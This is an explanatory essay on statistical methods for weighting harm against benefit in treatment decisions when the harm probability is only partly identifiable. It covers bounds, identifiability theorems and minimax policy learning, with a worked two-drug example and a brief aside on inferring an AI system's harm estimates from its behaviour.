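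In the asymmetric utility table, the useful and harmful entries add up to u_g − u_l − 2c, while the harmless and useless entries add up to −2c. The two sums are equal only if u_l = u_g. A utility defined on observed outcomes can still make the loss from a harmful treatment larger than the gain from a useful one, but only if its penalties for treatments that change nothing add up to the difference.

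The two drugs show what goes wrong. Suppose that a hospital counts a death after treatment as five times as bad as a death without treatment. It sets L1 and L0 to 1, D0 to 0 and D1 to −4. Compare this with the counterfactual utility that has u_g = 1, u_l = 5 and no cost:

| | Counterfactual utility | Observed-outcome utility |
|---|---|---|
| Useful treatment | +1 | +1 |
| Harmful treatment | −5 | −5 |
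| Harmless treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Useless treatment | 0 | −4 |
| Treatment 1, per 100 patients | +30 | −50 |
| Treatment 2, per 100 patients | −10 | −50 |

The observed-outcome utility differs from the counterfactual utility in only one of the four strata, where it applies a penalty of 4 for each patient who would have died anyway. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 such patients in every hundred, so the hospital rejects it even though it harms no one. Different values for L1, D1, L0 and D0 could make the hospital accept treatment 1, but it would then also have to accept treatment 2, because the two drugs have the same survival rates.

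Koch and Imai derive the same condition from a more general argument in their paper on counterfactual loss. With two actions and a treatment cost that is the same in every stratum, a loss based on observed outcomes can reproduce the asymmetric rule in every population only if harm and benefit have equal weight.

Some people have preferences that fit the constraint. A doctor might object strongly to useless treatment because an invasive procedure makes a dying patient's last days worse. If the penalty for useless treatment balances the extra weight on harm, as it does in the right-hand column of the table, observed outcomes capture the preference exactly. But someone worried only about harm, and not about futile treatment, would get the wrong rule.

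Treatments that never harm anyone are also an exception. Koch and Imai show that for these treatments the two survival rates are enough to evaluate any counterfactual loss on a yes-or-no outcome, and with two actions an ordinary loss leads to the same decisions. But the extra weight on harm has no effect when nobody is harmed.

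## Why data cannot settle how much harm an action causes

The rule for weighting harm requires the harm probability, e01, which was given in the examples so far. A hospital would have to determine it from data, but even a flawless randomized trial doesn't provide enough information to do so.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

In a hypothetical trial of treatment 2, so large that chance plays no part, half of the patients take the drug and 80% of them survive. The other half go untreated, and 50% of them survive. Each patient contributes one outcome, so the trial shows how many people survive under each option but not whether the same people would survive under both. A doctor could try a headache pill and no pill on one patient in different weeks, assuming nothing else changed in between, but a patient who dies under one option cannot try the other.

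Write s1 for the survival rate with treatment and s0 for the rate without it. The four strata have to add up to 100% and reproduce both survival rates. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one share stays free. Once someone guesses e01, the other three follow:

- always survivors: e11 = s0 − e01;
- responders: e10 = τ + e01;
- never survivors: e00 = 1 − s1 − e01.

The only limit on the guess is that no share can be negative, which gives

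max(0, −τ) ≤ e01 ≤ min(s0, 1 − s1)

The upper limit is the smaller of two groups, those who would survive untreated and those who would die if treated, because everyone harmed by treatment belongs to both. The lower limit is above zero only when treatment reduces survival. If treatment causes a net loss of ten lives per hundred people, it must harm at least ten of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues use these limits, which statisticians call Fréchet bounds. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the trial, so no other analysis of the same two rates could narrow the range.

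In the running example the range is 0 to 20%. Here are three populations that would all produce the same trial:

| Per 100 patients | Nobody harmed | 10 harmed | 20 harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always survivors | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Responders | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Never survivors | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Score at a weight ratio of 5 | +30 | −10 | −50 |

The first column is treatment 1 and the second is treatment 2. In the third, the drug saves everyone the disease would have killed but kills 20 other people. A hospital with a weight ratio of 5 should treat in the first case and not in the other two, but it cannot tell from the trial which case it is in. At a ratio of 2.5 or below, it doesn't need to know, because treating is at least as good as not treating even if the drug harms 20 in every hundred people.

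The width of the range equals the smallest of the trial's four rates (survival and death, with and without treatment). If 99% of patients survive on the drug, the uncertainty about harm is at most one percentage point. The uncertainty is greatest when half the patients survive in both arms. The drug might then have no effect on anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half.

A causal model produces a single figure for harm by making assumptions. The 10% for treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is unrelated to robustness against the disease. The figure would be 20% if every allergic patient were robust and zero if none were, yet in all three cases survival would be 80% with the treatment and 50% without it. Richens and colleagues describe in an appendix how to put an upper bound on the harm when the causal model is unknown.

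### Which objectives a trial can evaluate

Koch and Imai ask which counterfactual objectives, such as harm-weighted utilities, can be evaluated from data. They work with losses, where lower is better, and call a policy's average loss its risk. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they prove that the difference in risk between every pair of policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive in the potential outcomes. The theorem applies to data from a good trial or from ordinary records that meet the conditions for estimating an average effect.

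With two actions, an additive loss has the form

loss = w0(action, Y(0)) + w1(action, Y(1)) + r(Y(0), Y(1))

Each w term depends on a single potential outcome. The r term can combine the two outcomes in any way, but it can't depend on the action. With more than two actions, there is one w term for each action.

This form is enough because we can average its terms separately. Averaging a w term takes only the survival rate under one action, which the trial supplies. Nobody can compute the average of r, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's risk from another's.

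The proof that nothing else will do rests on a swap. Take one always survivor and one never survivor out of the population, and put a responder and a harmed person in their place. With treatment, one member of the old pair survived, and one member of the new pair does (the responder). Without treatment, it is again one of each (this time the harmed person). Both survival rates are unchanged, so the data are too. If data can determine how treating everyone compares with treating nobody, the swap must leave that comparison alone. Therefore

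gain(always survivor) + gain(never survivor) = gain(responder) + gain(harmed)

where "gain" is the value of treating a person of that kind instead of leaving them untreated. Any gain that satisfies this equation splits into one term for Y(1) and another for Y(0). The loss from not treating can then serve as r, which makes the whole loss additive. More actions or more outcomes allow more kinds of swap, and Koch and Imai use linear algebra to show that only additive losses survive all of them.

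Utilities based on observed outcomes have to satisfy this equation, but the asymmetric utility does so only if u_l = u_g, which would remove the "do no harm" asymmetry. Otherwise, each swap changes the value of treating by u_g − u_l without changing the data. Ten swaps per hundred patients turn treatment 1 into treatment 2. At a weight ratio of 5, each swap lowers the score by four points, so the score falls from +30 to −10.

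Any objective that weights harm and benefit differently, while treating useless and harmless treatment only as costs, has this difficulty. But the theorem concerns what data can determine in every possible population. In a particular population the bounds may meet, as they do when nobody dies on the drug. The right decision can also be clear when the data don't determine the exact difference in risk, as it was at weight ratios up to 2.5. The proof covers finitely many actions and outcomes, and Koch and Imai leave continuous ones, such as a drug dose or a symptom score, to future work.

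### With two actions, an additive loss adds nothing new

With two actions, no additive loss captures even part of the concern about harm. Koch and Imai prove that every additive loss then ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the action taken and its outcome.

Suppose a doctor counts a death as a loss of 1 and adds a regret of 0.25 whenever the other option would have saved the patient. The regret depends on an outcome that didn't happen, and it applies both to treated patients who die but would have survived untreated and to untreated patients who die but would have survived with treatment. If treatment raises the survival rate by τ, treating a patient instead of leaving them untreated changes the expected loss by −τ − 0.25τ, or −1.25τ. The doctor therefore decides as if a death were a loss of 1.25 instead of 1, and when treatment has no cost, the regret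 changes no decision.

With three or more actions, additive losses can lead to different decisions from ordinary losses. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee outright, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. They set the loss at 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention, and assume that detention prevents all crime. In their hypothetical population, 40% of arrestees would commit no crime if released outright, and 45% would commit none under supervision. The average ordinary loss is then 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so a judge who minimizes it detains everyone.

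Now add a regret for harshness. Detention incurs a regret of r for each milder option that would have been enough to prevent a crime, and supervision incurs r/10 if outright release would have been enough. The losses become:

| Decision | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Release outright | 0.60 |
| Supervise | 0.58 + 0.04r |
| Detain | 0.30 + 0.85r |

Detention is best when r is below about 0.35, supervision is best from there to 0.5, and releasing everyone is best above 0.5. These figures all come from rates that can be estimated from data.

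No ordinary loss can reproduce the judge's preferences in every population. At r = 0.4, the judge prefers supervision to detention in the population above. If only 20% would stay out of trouble on outright release, with everything else unchanged, the judge would prefer detention. An ordinary loss compares supervision with detention using only the outcomes under those two options, so it would rank them the same way in both populations.

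This works because detention burdens everyone the judge detains, and the only open question is whether that person needed it, which depends on a single potential outcome. But to find that a drug harmed someone, we need to know two potential outcomes for the same patient: death with the drug and survival without it. Koch and Imai consider a similar harm in the bail example, adding an extra penalty for releasing a person who commits a crime and would not have done so under supervision. This penalty also depends on a pair of outcomes, so adding it makes the risk unidentifiable again.

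The two types become harder to tell apart by eye as the number of actions grows, so Koch and Imai provide a test that needs no data. The user lists the loss for every combination of action and potential outcomes. The loss is additive exactly when a set of linear equations has a solution, which a standard solver can check. Any solution also gives the formula for computing differences in risk from observable rates. With two actions and two outcomes, the user chooses eight losses, which must satisfy only one equation, the one from the swap. In 2019, Ang Li and Judea Pearl found a stricter condition, with two equations, that makes the risk itself identifiable and not only differences in risk. The number of losses grows quickly, from 24 for three actions to 10,240 for ten. The test is still an easy way for a hospital designing an objective to learn in advance whether a trial will be able to evaluate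 it.

### Assuming that treatment never hurts

The quickest way to make harm measurable from data is to assume monotonicity, which in its simplest form means that treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. Koch and Imai prove that under this assumption every counterfactual loss on a yes-or-no outcome becomes additive. But with only two actions, as noted earlier, the assumption leaves no harm for the weight to apply to.

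Monotonicity is also hard to check. A trial can refute it by finding a group of people who do worse with treatment on average. But whenever treatment helps on average in every group, zero harm is within the bounds, so the data are compatible with monotonicity. Treatments 1 and 2 both pass this check, so a hospital that relied on it would record treatment 2 as harmless, even though one patient in ten dies from it who would otherwise have lived.

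With three actions, estimated harm can be above zero even under monotonicity, but the estimate may be badly wrong. In the bail example, monotonicity means that anyone who offends under supervision would also offend if released outright. The share of people who offend only if released outright would then be 45% − 40% = 5%. In Koch and Imai's population the true share is 25%, but another 20% offend only under supervision, which reduces the difference between the two rates to 5 percentage points.

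### Predicting who would have survived

Recorded characteristics of people can narrow the range of possible harm, even without the assumption that no one is harmed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people an intervention would leave worse off, given data with only one outcome per person. The method applies the bounds within each group of similar people, then averages over the groups. Using finer groups can tighten the bounds but cannot loosen them.

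How much they tighten it depends on what the characteristics predict. Suppose that doctors can sort patients into two equally large groups by their chances of surviving untreated. In the model behind the running example, the bounds on harm would be:

| Untreated survival in the two groups | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (no prediction) | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% |
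| 80% and 20% | 0 to 14% | 0 to 20% |
| 95% and 5% | 0 to 3.5% | 7.5 to 12.5% |
| 100% and 0% (perfect prediction) | 0 | 10% |

An excellent prognosis nearly settles how much harm each drug causes, but one that is only fairly good barely helps. If the hospital could predict perfectly which patients were going to live, it could count how many of them die on each drug.

Some characteristics seem informative but do not narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a test could identify the 40% of patients on whom treatment 1 has no effect. Their survival rate is 50% with or without the drug. We would see the same rates if the drug saved some of these patients and killed equally many, so the range for treatment 1 stays at 0 to 20%.

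An analyst has to estimate the survival rates within each group, often with machine learning, and errors in these estimates could make the bounds misleading. Kallus's method stays accurate when some of the estimated functions are wrong. When most of them are wrong, it still gives valid bounds, though wider than necessary. He argues that reporting such a range is more credible than giving a single figure for something he calls "unknowable".

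### Adding records of what people chose

Li and Pearl, and later Mueller and Pearl, supplement trial data with records of people who decided for themselves whether to take the treatment. A person's choice may carry information about how they would respond, so unmeasured differences between these people are useful here, though they are normally a reason to distrust such records.

In Mueller and Pearl's example of a drug that saves only women's lives but both saves and kills men, the numbers behind that conclusion are as follows:

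| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Records: choose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Records: survive, having chosen it | 70% | 27% |
| Records: survive, having declined it | 70% | 70% |

From the trial alone, the harm probability is between 0 and 21% for either sex. The records settle the figure for men. Men who chose the drug and survived make up 49% of all men (70% of the 70% who chose it). The trial shows that only 49% of men would survive if everyone took the drug, so none of the men who declined it would have survived on it. Of those who declined, 70% lived, and they are 21% of all men. The drug would have killed all of them, so the harm probability for men is exactly 21%.

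For women, by contrast, the same subtraction gives a harm probability of zero. Women who chose the drug and survived are 18.9% of all women. To reach the trial's 48.9% survival rate on the drug, all of the 30% who declined it would also have to survive on it, so it would have harmed none of them. It also harmed none of the women who took it, because the 21% of women who would survive without the drug all declined it.

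This is a clever use of data that most analysts would discard, but the example is extreme. Every survival rate that the subtraction produces is either 0 or 100%, so the bounds shrink to a point. Rates in between would leave a range. The method also requires that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug works equally well whether people choose it or are assigned it. If men in the trial were sicker than men in the records, the calculation could show harm where there was none.

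Among the men, everyone whom the drug would save chose it, and everyone whom it would kill declined it. If the men decide for themselves, 70% survive, compared with 49% if they all take the drug. If a doctor could ask each man what he would choose before prescribing, the answer would be another recorded characteristic. An ordinary rule that maximizes survival would then treat only the men who want the drug. It would harm nobody, so the doctor would not need to put a weight on harm.

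### Objections to relying on strata

Some statisticians think treatment decisions should not depend on unobservable strata at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach of Pearl and his collaborators "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm in practice. They object to caring about the outcome that would supposedly have followed from the treatment not given, since nobody can ever observe it. They defend standard decision theory, which compares what will happen under each option. For a choice between treating and not treating, this comparison requires only s1 and s0, which a trial provides.

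Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud take a milder position in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). They contrast the counterfactual approach with an "interventionist" one that uses only what experiments can observe. They question the claim that the counterfactual approach naturally fits medical ethics and legal practice, and they warn that when the outcome is death, this approach will generally lead to more deaths. The warning is true almost by definition, because the rule they compare that approach with maximizes survival. They do not call for a ban, but ask researchers and doctors to understand both approaches and their consequences.

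After Mueller and Pearl replied to them, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answered with a general result in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. They say that judgements of harm from analyses with and without counterfactuals will always agree, so people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The bounds suggest a reason for so much agreement. Within any group of similar people, the lower bound on harm is above zero only if treatment lowers the group's average survival. Data can therefore prove that a treatment harms someone only if some group does worse with it. That group is the men who declined the drug in the earlier case, and the patients with a 95% chance of surviving untreated in the table of prognoses, whose chances treatment 2 cuts to 80%. An ordinary rule that uses the same characteristics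 would already leave those patients untreated. Among the people it does treat, the lower bound on harm is always zero, so no amount of data of this kind could prove that the ordinary rule harms anyone.

This is a strong point against anyone who expects counterfactual analysis to uncover harms that ordinary analysis misses. It doesn't settle the harder case, where treatment helps every group on average and the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 20%. A doctor with a weight ratio of 5 would act differently at the two ends of that range. Dawid and Senn would tell the doctor to ignore the difference. But a quantity can matter to a decision without being observable, and Kallus considers the number of people harmed clearly material even though nobody can know it. Koch and Imai, writing with Strzalecki, answer Dawid and Senn much as they answered the Russian roulette objection, by saying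 that the choice of utility function is up to the decision maker.

The reply by Koch, Imai and their co-author answers only half of the objection. A doctor may be entitled to care about the strata and still be unable to compute the objective. Choosing a policy then requires either an assumption about how the outcomes pair up or a rule for acting when harm is known only within bounds. The assumption can determine the answer unnoticed, as the independence of allergy and robustness did in the running example. The rule keeps the uncertainty visible but requires choosing which mistakes to guard against.

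### An AI system's own estimate of harm

The same gap appears when an outsider tries to infer how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that the system acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the system. The model's predictions then match the two survival rates. But two systems with such models could recommend the same drug to every patient even if one model implies that the drug harms nobody and the other that it harms one patient in five.

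The paper gives limits on the system's estimate of harm, but it cannot do the same for one common measure of fairness, because any observed behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are perfectly fair.

The printed limits on harm appear to be wrong, though. For the running example they are 30% to 50%, a range that contains neither treatment's true harm but is correct for the share of always survivors. Replacing the survival rate under the system's decision with the death rate gives the bounds from the start of this section, 0 to 20%. With that correction, someone who watches the system learns exactly as much about the harm it expects as they would learn about the harm itself from a perfect trial.

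## Learning a policy when harm is known only within bounds

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume the worst about the unknown harm probability. For each candidate policy, they find the value of e01 within the bounds that maximizes the policy's loss relative to a fixed alternative. They then choose the policy whose maximum loss is smallest, which is called a minimax approach. It requires no assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. But someone has to choose the alternative, and in the running example that choice can determine whether anyone gets treated.

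### The comparison policy

The alternative is called the comparison policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider three: treating nobody, treating everybody, and doing what a decision maker who knew the harm probability would do.

The default action determines who counts as harmed, while the comparison policy is only the baseline for measuring another policy's losses. A hospital that already gives treatment 2 to everyone can keep "no treatment" as the default, so that a patient who dies of an allergy to the treatment but would have lived without it still counts as harmed. At the same time, it can use "treat everybody" as the comparison policy, since that is what a new policy would replace.

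The choice of comparison policy matters because the policy's value can depend on the unknown harm probability, so each comparison has a different worst case. If the hospital knew that probability, subtracting the comparison policy's value from every candidate's score would leave their ranking unchanged. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) uses the same approach for a related problem and notes that the user must specify the comparison policy in advance.

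### Three rules for the same trial

To keep the formulas short, set the cost of treatment to zero and u_g to 1, so that u_l is the weight ratio. The gain from treating one person is then

τ − (u_l − 1)·e01

In the running example, τ is 0.3 and e01 lies between 0 and 0.2. When u_l is above 1, the gain is smallest at the upper bound of e01 and largest at the lower bound.

Compared with never treating, a policy can lose only by treating people, and it loses most if treatment does as much harm as the data allow. The hospital should therefore treat only if

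τ ≥ (u_l − 1) × (upper bound on e01)

With the trial's numbers, 0.3 ≥ (u_l − 1) × 0.2, so the hospital refuses treatment at any weight ratio above 2.5.

This rule simplifies because the upper bound on the probability of harm is the smaller of two rates, survival without treatment and death with it. The hospital treats if treatment multiplies the survival rate by at least u_l or divides the death rate by at least u_l. Here survival rises from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, and deaths fall from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, so the hospital treats if u_l is at most 2.5. The simplified rule doesn't include the probability of harm, so the hospital can apply it using the two survival rates from a trial.

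Compared with always treating, a policy can lose only by leaving people untreated, and it loses most if treatment harms as few people as possible. When treatment helps on average, the data allow zero harm, so the gain in this case is simply τ. The hospital then treats whenever τ is at least zero, however heavily it weights harm. This is the ordinary rule, so the comparison in effect switches the harm weight off. (If u_l is below 1, the roles swap. Comparing with never treating gives the ordinary rule, and comparing with always treating can favour treatment even where it does slightly worse on average.)

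The third comparison is with the best policy of someone who knows the harm probability. A policy's shortfall from that best policy is its regret, and minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the running example, the largest regrets occur when the drug harms either nobody or 20 people in every hundred:

| Weight ratio | Gain from treating 100 patients, nobody harmed | Gain, 20 harmed | Largest regret from treating | Largest regret from refusing |
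|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +30 | +10 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | +30 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | +30 | −30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | +30 | −50 | 50 | 30 |

The two regrets are equal at a ratio of 4, and above that the hospital refuses treatment.

The proof in the *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities"* works the same way for any group. The hospital treats when the largest possible gain is at least as big as the largest possible loss. This is equivalent to assuming that e01 is at the midpoint of its bounds. The midpoint here is 0.1, so the hospital treats when 0.3 ≥ (u_l − 1) × 0.1, which again gives u_l ≤ 4. Cui (2021) points out in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* that, for a similar problem, minimax regret without randomization coincides with a version of the Hurwicz criterion that scores each option by the average of its best and worst cases.

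For a treatment that helps on average, the lower bound on harm is zero, so the midpoint of the bounds is half the upper bound. A hospital that uses minimax regret with a harm-aversion coefficient of λ therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses never treating as its baseline and a coefficient of λ/2.

### How much of the refusal comes from ignorance

A decision maker who knew the harm probability would never refuse treatment 1, which harms nobody, and would refuse treatment 2 above a weight ratio of 4, since it saves four people for each one it harms. Here are those verdicts next to the ones based on the trial alone:

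| Weight ratio | Treatment 1, harm known | Treatment 2, harm known | Harm unknown, compared with never treating | Harm unknown, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 | Treat | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 2.5 to 4 | Treat | Treat | Refuse | Treat |
| Above 4 | Treat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the drug is treatment 1, every refusal comes from ignorance and leads to 30 more deaths per hundred patients. If it is treatment 2, refusals above 4 come from the preference about harm. Refusals between 2.5 and 4 come from ignorance, and only a hospital that uses never treating as its baseline makes them.

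Minimax regret matches the informed decision about treatment 2 only because the true harm happens to lie at the midpoint of the bounds. It lies there because half of the patients survive untreated and the allergy is independent of whether they would. If the drug harmed 20 in every 100 people, an informed decision maker would refuse it when the weight on harm exceeded 2.5, while a hospital using minimax regret would treat up to a weight of 4. Not knowing the true harm can therefore also lead to too much treatment.

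The last two columns apply to both drugs, because they produce the same trial results. This is a serious limitation, because the contrast between treatment 1 and treatment 2 was the original reason for counting harm separately, and a hospital that applies the minimax method to these survival rates has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Narrower bounds help a great deal, though. Suppose doctors can again sort patients into two equally large groups, with a 95% and a 5% chance of surviving untreated. A hospital that compares with never treating would then treat up to these weight ratios:

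| Group | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% survive untreated | 2.5 | Never treats |
| 5% survive untreated | 12.4 | 16 |

In the second group, treatment 1 raises survival from 5% to 62%, a factor of 12.4, and treatment 2 raises it to 80%, a factor of 16. In the first group, treatment 2 lowers survival, so the hospital would withhold it even under the ordinary rule. At a weight ratio of 5, the hospital previously withheld treatment 1 from everyone, but now it withholds it only from patients with a good prognosis. This reduces the lives lost to its ignorance from 30 per hundred patients to 1.5.

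### Who picks the comparison policy

Ben-Michael and colleagues argue that treating everybody and treating nobody are natural baselines, because one or the other is often what would happen without a data-driven policy. They also say that researchers often study minimax regret because the alternatives tend to be too conservative. The main alternative is maximin, which chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed utility.

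Maximin implicitly chooses a comparison policy through the utilities it assigns to untreated patients. If every untreated patient counts as zero, maximin gives the same rule as comparing with never treating. If leaving a patient untreated instead has utility u_l when treatment would have harmed them and −u_g when it would have saved them, maximin gives the same rule as comparing with always treating. The difference in utility between treating a patient and not treating them is the same in both versions, so a decision maker who knew each patient's outcome with and without treatment would act the same under either.

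The harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues naturally includes a version of this choice. When the default is no treatment, an untreated patient's expected utility is the known survival rate. Replacing expected harm with its upper bound therefore gives the same rule as comparing with never treating, and the running example's threshold of 2.5 corresponds to a harm-aversion coefficient of 1.5.

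Sarvet and Stensrud object to this freedom to choose a criterion in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. They point out that regret minimization is only one of several well-understood criteria, and different criteria generally lead to different decisions even as the sample grows. An investigator who doesn't use counterfactual utilities has one less subjective choice to make. Cui goes further and concludes that no rule is best in every sense when the data give only a range of possible values.

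The objection is a good one, because two hospitals with the same trial data and the same weight ratio of 3 can make opposite decisions about the same drug without either misreading the data. Changing the comparison policy can have the same effect as halving λ, so a published weight ratio means little without its comparison policy. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' study of right heart catheterization, an invasive heart test, the learned policies also varied substantially with the comparison policy.

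### From records to a rule

So far, the survival rates have been exact and the same for everyone. In practice, the hospital has to estimate rates that vary with patients' characteristics, and it may want a rule simple enough to print on a card. Algorithm 1 estimates these rates and learns such a rule for a hospital that weights harm above benefit and compares policies with never treating.

The analyst first fits two models. The outcome model predicts each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment, and the treatment model predicts their chance of having received treatment. In a trial, the chance of treatment is already known. The analyst fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that a patient's own outcome doesn't influence their prediction.

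The next step combines the two models into doubly robust scores. Every patient gets a score for treatment, Γ1, and a score for no treatment, Γ0. For the action the patient didn't receive, the score is just the outcome model's prediction. For the action they did receive, it is

prediction + (actual outcome − prediction) / (probability of receiving that action)

Suppose a trial assigns treatment by coin flip, and the model predicts 80% survival with treatment and 50% without. A treated patient who survives has Γ1 = 0.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.2, and one who dies has Γ1 = 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8. Both values fall outside the range of possible survival rates, but over the whole trial Γ1 averages 0.8, the true survival rate under treatment.

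The scores are "doubly robust" because their average is right if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right. Suppose the outcome model predicts 70% survival with treatment when the true rate is 80%. With the correct treatment probabilities, the correction adds back the missing 10 points. If the treatment model is also wrong, and estimates the chance of treatment at 40% instead of 50%, the average comes to 82.5%. The error is 2.5 points instead of 10, because the correction leaves only the product of the two models' errors. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, used scores like these to learn policies under constraints such as a budget or a simple form.

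The third step, which is specific to harm, is to determine for each kind of patient whether the upper limit on harm is the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it, whichever is smaller. The death rate is smaller when the two survival rates add up to more than 100%, or equivalently, when these patients are more likely to survive either way than to die either way. The analyst can check this using the outcome model's predictions or train a separate classifier on Γ1 + Γ0 − 1.

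The answer determines how much each score counts:

| Which is likelier? | Weight on Γ1 | Weight on Γ0 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving either way | u_l | −1 | 1 − u_l |
| Dying either way | 1 | −u_l | 0 |

In the running example, surviving either way is likelier, because 80% and 50% add up to 130%. At a weight ratio of 2, each patient's total is 2Γ1 − Γ0 − 1:

| Patient | Share of trial | Γ1 | Γ0 | Total |
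|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, survived | 40% | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| Treated, died | 10% | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Untreated, survived | 25% | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Untreated, died | 25% | 0.8 | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The average total is +0.1, the worst-case gain from the formula (0.3 − 0.2), so the hospital treats. With equal weights on harm and benefit, a patient who died on the drug would have a total of −1.3 instead of −3.1.

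The last step is to find the rule that maximizes the sum of the totals of the patients it would treat. This is a weighted classification problem in which the sign of each patient's total gives the label (treat if positive, don't treat if negative) and its size gives the weight. Off-the-shelf software can solve it for several kinds of rule, including short decision trees. A simple rule often has to give the same treatment to patients with different prospects, and the weights then determine which patients it misclassifies.

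### What minimax regret adds

Algorithm 2, for minimax regret, divides patients into three groups:

- If treatment is worthwhile even with the most harm the data allow, the hospital treats. A rule that leaves such a patient out loses the largest possible gain.
- If treatment isn't worthwhile even with the least harm the data allow, the hospital doesn't treat. A rule that includes such a patient loses the largest possible loss.
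- If the answer depends on the harm probability, the patient's total is the largest possible gain minus the largest possible loss.

Sorting the patients takes more classifiers, three in total at zero cost and four if treatment is costly. The three at zero cost are the policy from Algorithm 1, which identifies the first group; the ordinary policy, which only has to determine whether treatment helps on average; and the classifier for patients who would survive either way or die either way.

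Assuming the midpoint harm for everyone, without the sorting, gives the same decisions as minimax regret when the rule can treat every kind of patient differently. It can fail for a simple rule, because the midpoint understates the largest possible gain for patients in the first group. At a weight ratio of 2, treating a hundred patients in the running example gains between 10 and 30. Minimax regret uses the upper value, 30, while the midpoint gives 20.

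Ben-Michael and colleagues measure regret against the best policy of any form, even when the learned rule has to be simple. Part of the regret therefore comes from requiring a simple rule, and it would remain even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the harm.

### What the error bounds cover

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a learned policy can be than the best policy of the same form. For Algorithm 1, the limit has three main parts and holds with high probability.

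The first part is overfitting, which grows with the complexity of the rules being considered. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. It is also larger if some patients had almost no chance of receiving one of the actions. The second part is the product of the errors in the outcome and treatment models, as in the 2.5-point example. Both parts also appear in ordinary policy learning.

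The third part comes from choosing the wrong upper limit on harm, and it is proportional to the difference between u_l and u_g. Most of these mistakes are small. If survival is 50% without treatment and 52% with it, the two limits are 50% and 48%, so choosing the wrong one changes the upper limit on harm by only two percentage points. The error therefore depends mostly on patients whose limits are far apart, and the analyst is less likely to choose the wrong limit for them. If few patients have nearly equal limits, halving the error in the survival predictions cuts this part to about a quarter. D'Adamo (2021), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, found the same pattern when the average effect is known only within bounds. The objective there has kinks, and the guarantees depend on how many cases lie near them.

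For minimax regret, the limit also includes the errors of the extra classifiers and policies that Algorithm 2 has to learn first.

These results show how fast the error shrinks, but they are too loose for planning a study. With 10,000 patients in a coin-flip trial, a weight ratio of 2 and 95% confidence, the overfitting part of the error limit alone is at least 1.4 per patient, on a scale where saving a life counts as 1. The worst-case gain in the running example was only 0.1, and reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about two million patients.

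The limits also don't account for the loss caused by not knowing the harm probability. They apply to the worst-case loss, so a hospital that refuses treatment 1 at a weight ratio of 5 makes no error by this standard.

### The simulation

A simulation can show that loss because its designer knows which stratum everyone belongs to. In the supplement's simulation, each person has a single characteristic that affects their chance of being in each stratum, and a coin flip determines treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 on samples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 people, 1,000 times for each size. The policies were simple cut-offs on the characteristic, u_g was 1, and u_l ranged from 0.6 to 1.4.

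The classifiers made fewer mistakes as the samples grew, and the true regret fell too. It kept falling when harm and benefit had equal weights. When the weights were unequal, it levelled off above zero at a value that depended on the weights, and for the lowest values of u_l it was almost flat from the start. The remaining regret came from not knowing the harm probability, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

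The simulation supports the theory but is a mild test, because a weight ratio of 1.4 is far below the thresholds of 2.5 and 4, and the plotted regrets are at most a few hundredths. In the running example, by comparison, a hospital with a ratio of 5 that refuses treatment 1 has a true regret of 0.3 per patient, no matter how large its trial is. The simulation also used simpler scores that rely only on the treatment probabilities, so it doesn't test the doubly robust scores that Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend for real records.

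### Finer outcomes and more actions

The analysis so far assumes a yes-or-no action and a good-or-bad outcome. For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as a symptom score, one objective proposed in the supplement is the average effect minus a penalty times the probability that treatment makes a person worse. To bound that probability, the analyst has to estimate the whole distribution of scores with and without treatment, then search all possible scores for the point where the two distributions differ most. This takes more data and stronger assumptions than estimating two survival rates.

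The bounds can also be so wide that they are nearly useless. Suppose a drug raises the average score by 10 points, and scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points with or without it. These are roughly the figures in the aripiprazole trials. The share of patients whom the drug makes worse could then be anything from 0 to 80%. Another limitation is that the penalty is the same whether a patient loses half a point or fifty, whereas the harm term of Richens and colleagues grows with the size of the loss.

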